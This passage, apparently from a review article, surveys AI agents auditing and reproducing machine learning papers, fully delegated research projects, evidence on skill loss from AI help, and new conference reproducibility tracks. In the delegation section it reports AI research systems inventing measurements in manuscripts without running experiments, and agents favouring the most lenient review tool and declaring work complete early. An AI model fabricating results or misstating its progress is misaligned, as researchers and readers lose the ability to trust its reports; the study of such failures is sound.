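Most published claims are never tested independently, so even an imperfect test by an agent can add information. The benefit depends on how long a person needs to confirm the agent's findings. A counterexample to a theorem or a line of code that contradicts the paper may take minutes to check. But a score that doesn't match the paper's can have many causes, and ruling them out may take new training runs.

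In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues limited their audit to findings that are quick to check. They had an agent compare 100 papers with their released code. It reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, and cited the relevant passage and lines of code for each. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial findings also count as mistakes. This error rate is much lower than the contradictory verdicts in the challenge would suggest, although a discrepancy between a paper and its code doesn't by itself show that the paper's conclusion is wrong.

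Automated checking also creates work for people who did not ask for it. About 510 papers in the challenge had at least one falsified or contested claim, and reviewing them at half a day each would take about 255 working days. The authors know their papers best, but a participant can produce 19 logbooks a day, far more than authors could be expected to answer.

A badly worded verdict can also damage a reputation. In July, SAI, a company co-founded by a University of Chicago professor, had agents test the 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks. An article in the Chinese technology press, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), reports that SAI completed 105 full reproductions and confirmed more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers. A second article, 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), counts only the 92 papers with at least five testable claims and describes 58 of them as impossible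 to reproduce.

Those 58 are the papers for which the agents confirmed no more than 40% of the claims. As 程 also explains, the causes include missing files and broken libraries, and four papers relied on models that are no longer available. None of this shows that the claims are false, but the audit did find some clear errors. One paper claimed that its method trained just 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the released model 6.31% had been trained.

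SAI's median cost for a full reproduction was about $8,900 per paper, with 17 papers above $100,000, according to 机器之心. Claims that depend on large training runs, including many in reinforcement learning, will therefore mostly go untested even if agents do all the labor for free.

On balance, the challenge probably improved the research record, because it led to corrections that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Its verdicts are safer to use as leads for a person to check than as ratings of the papers. A researcher who finds a wrong equation or an unused setting can report it immediately. If the only evidence is a score that doesn't match, the researcher should run the controls and repeat the runs before reporting it.

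### Delegating a whole project

Testing a claim from an existing paper is a limited task. Two studies had agents do much more of the research, including writing the final manuscript, and people judged the results poor in both.

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) turned eight award-winning ICML 2025 papers into specifications containing the hypotheses, experimental design, metrics and main findings. Six automated research systems then tried to produce a full manuscript from each specification. Three of the 48 attempts produced nothing, and eight produced manuscripts shorter than the three-page minimum. A panel of three reviewing models accepted ten of the remaining 37.

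Three people then reviewed each accepted manuscript. In 59% of the reviews, the reviewer identified fabricated or unsupported claims. The reviewers knew that AI systems had written the manuscripts, which may have made them stricter, but they saw only manuscripts that had already passed automated review. The correlation between people's and models' overall ratings was 0.29, too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small sample.

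The reviewers may also have missed some fabricated results. One system, CycleResearcher, writes manuscripts without running any experiments, so any new measurement it reports must be invented. Reviewers flagged unsupported claims in only 33% of evaluations of its manuscripts, the lowest rate of the four systems. Its manuscripts may have contained fewer measurements, or people may be unable to reliably recognize invented numbers from the text alone.

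Most of these systems used older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so current ones may fabricate less. The study still gives researchers a reason to have an agent run and record the experiment but not write the paper. Researchers can check a single number against a log, but a manuscript contains dozens of claims, and readers may believe them before anyone has checked them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used stronger models and a harder task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each question to an agent that could not see the paper. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't copy a published answer, and the graders know the problem well.

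R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes agents that used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional GPU credits. Without help, they read the literature, set up the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two papers. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticized the experimental design, unsupported conclusions and writing that made it hard to see what the agent had done.

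The agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235, so lack of money was not the problem. They had automated tools review their drafts, and the tools raised many of the objections that the original authors later made. The agents mostly failed to act on these objections and continued in unpromising directions. When the tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

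Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the graders may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents' tendency not to change direction matches what Lim and colleagues found. A researcher can reasonably delegate the kind of engineering these agents completed, but should still decide which hypothesis deserves a week of computing, when to give up on it and whether the evidence is good enough.

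Delegating a large job to agents can work well when existing software provides correct results to check against. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers eight projects from a report by OpenAI and academic partners. In one, agents rebuilt a genetics program of more than 20,000 lines, and their version gave the same result as the original for 99.8% of the test data. Across the projects, agents worked quickly on well-defined tasks but could not reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct. OpenAI makes some of the tools in the report, though this last finding is unfavorable to them.

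### What researchers lose by not writing the code

A researcher who delegates the engineering gets less practice at it, and may later be unable to judge the agent's work. In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin published an Anthropic experiment on this problem. Professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with randomly assigned access to an AI assistant, and then all took a quiz on it.

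*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that the engineers with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz than those without it and did not finish the task significantly faster. The two groups' average scores were about three-quarters of a standard deviation apart (an effect size of 0.738). If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a random engineer without AI would outscore a random engineer with it about 70% of the time.

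Shen and Tamkin also studied recordings of the engineers' screens. Engineers who engaged with the material while using AI tended to keep more of the learning than those who delegated the work to it. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those already keener to learn may have used it differently. The quiz measured what they knew soon after a single task, so it can't show how years of delegation affect a researcher.

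*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved performance at the time but lowered it afterwards by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask, so this difference alone doesn't show that the help lowered their scores.

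AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied without AI raised their test scores by 1.02 standard deviations in one session. Those with access to AI gained about a quarter more, and a smaller benefit remained a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of their initial advantage may not have come from learning.

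Experienced people may be better at using AI without letting it replace their practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this was not true of users who had been on teams for major competitions. This fits the idea that AI harms learning when it replaces practice and can help when it supplements it. The study shows only a correlation, because it did not assign users to different ways of practicing.

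None of these studies tested researchers reproducing machine learning papers. The closest evidence is from individual accounts and is mixed. Low understood his work best when he wrote the code himself, but Rahtz's months of coding did not improve his research ability. Some of the practice researchers give up by using agents may therefore be less valuable than it seems.

There is also a good argument that delegation is not new. Machine learning researchers have long used libraries to compute gradients and run operations on GPUs, and few of them could write those libraries. Senior researchers also give experiments to students and assistants. If a professor can supervise an experiment without writing its code, a researcher should be able to supervise an agent in the same way.

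The comparison with libraries works best for routine tasks. A widely used function has had many users who could find its faults, while an agent's implementation of a new method may have had none. Even wide use doesn't guarantee correctness, since five popular PPO implementations shared the same mistake. A researcher loses little by letting an agent install software, but takes a larger risk by not understanding the new method's loss function.

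The comparison with students leaves out that a student who runs a short experiment for a supervisor also learns how training fails and what a suspicious result looks like. Supervisors who give this work to an agent instead, as Papailiopoulos now does, will need another way to teach students these skills, or fewer people will be able to judge an agent's results later.

It seems sensible for individual researchers to keep practicing the skills they need to check an agent's work. They can work out small examples by hand, write the core function before seeing the agent's version, and predict each run's result before it finishes. When something breaks, they can ask the agent for an explanation or a hint before asking for a fix. The evidence on hints and solutions supports this approach, but no experiment has shown how much of this practice a researcher needs.

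### How conferences are responding

The NeurIPS 2026 *Call for Reproducibility Papers* adds the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, previously a separate venue, as a track at the December conference. The track accepts studies that confirm, partially replicate or fail to reproduce the results of papers published since 2025. It also covers AI tools that replicate papers, and studies that use or evaluate these tools.

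A study must first pass peer review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that takes submissions all year. The track's committee then checks mainly whether it fits the program. NeurIPS chose this order so that authors can get expert feedback and revise their work first (NeurIPS, *MLRC 2026*, 2026). Someone must therefore turn an agent's logbook into a paper that satisfies TMLR's reviewers before it can enter the track. This should keep out most unreliable verdicts, but a small correct finding, such as one wrong setting, may not be worth submitting.

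Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning conferences need a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Large conferences in the field have no editorial board that can attach a correction to a published paper or force its authors to withdraw it. Critics often turn to blogs and social media, where no independent reviewer checks their arguments. Without that review, an unfair accusation can harm a researcher whose work is sound, and researchers can dismiss valid criticism of their flawed work because it has not passed peer review.

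They chose the name because a paper can be misleading even when its numbers reproduce. For example, researchers might confirm the gains that persist with random rewards in a reproduction track but question them in a refutations track. The proposal would let the criticized paper's authors take part in the review, which would help catch mistakes like the false falsifications in the ICML challenge.

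Schaeffer's own work gives an idea of what a refutation takes. It targeted a paper on min-p, a rule for choosing which tokens a language model may write next. The paper reported a win rate of 52.01 for min-p and 50.07 for top-p, an alternative rule, but Schaeffer (2026) points out that each method had two available scores. The paper used the higher one for min-p and the lower one for top-p. Using the lower score for both would have reduced min-p's lead from 1.94 points to 0.07.

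Schaeffer's team then compared four such rules on GSM8K with nine models, 31 temperatures and three seeds, trying the same number of settings for each rule. All four performed about equally well. The comparison took about 6,000 GPU-hours, or $12,000 at $2 an hour. After two meetings, the min-p team added missing data and withdrew its figures on how widely people used the method.

A coding agent could launch and monitor most of those runs, so a refutations track would probably receive many more submissions now than when Schaeffer and colleagues proposed it. Each submission would still need a qualified reviewer. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 ordinary submissions in 2025, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe a shortage of people able to review them. A track that accepts agent-assisted refutations would therefore need strict requirements for submissions before review, such as a rerunnable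 experiment and a reply from the original authors.
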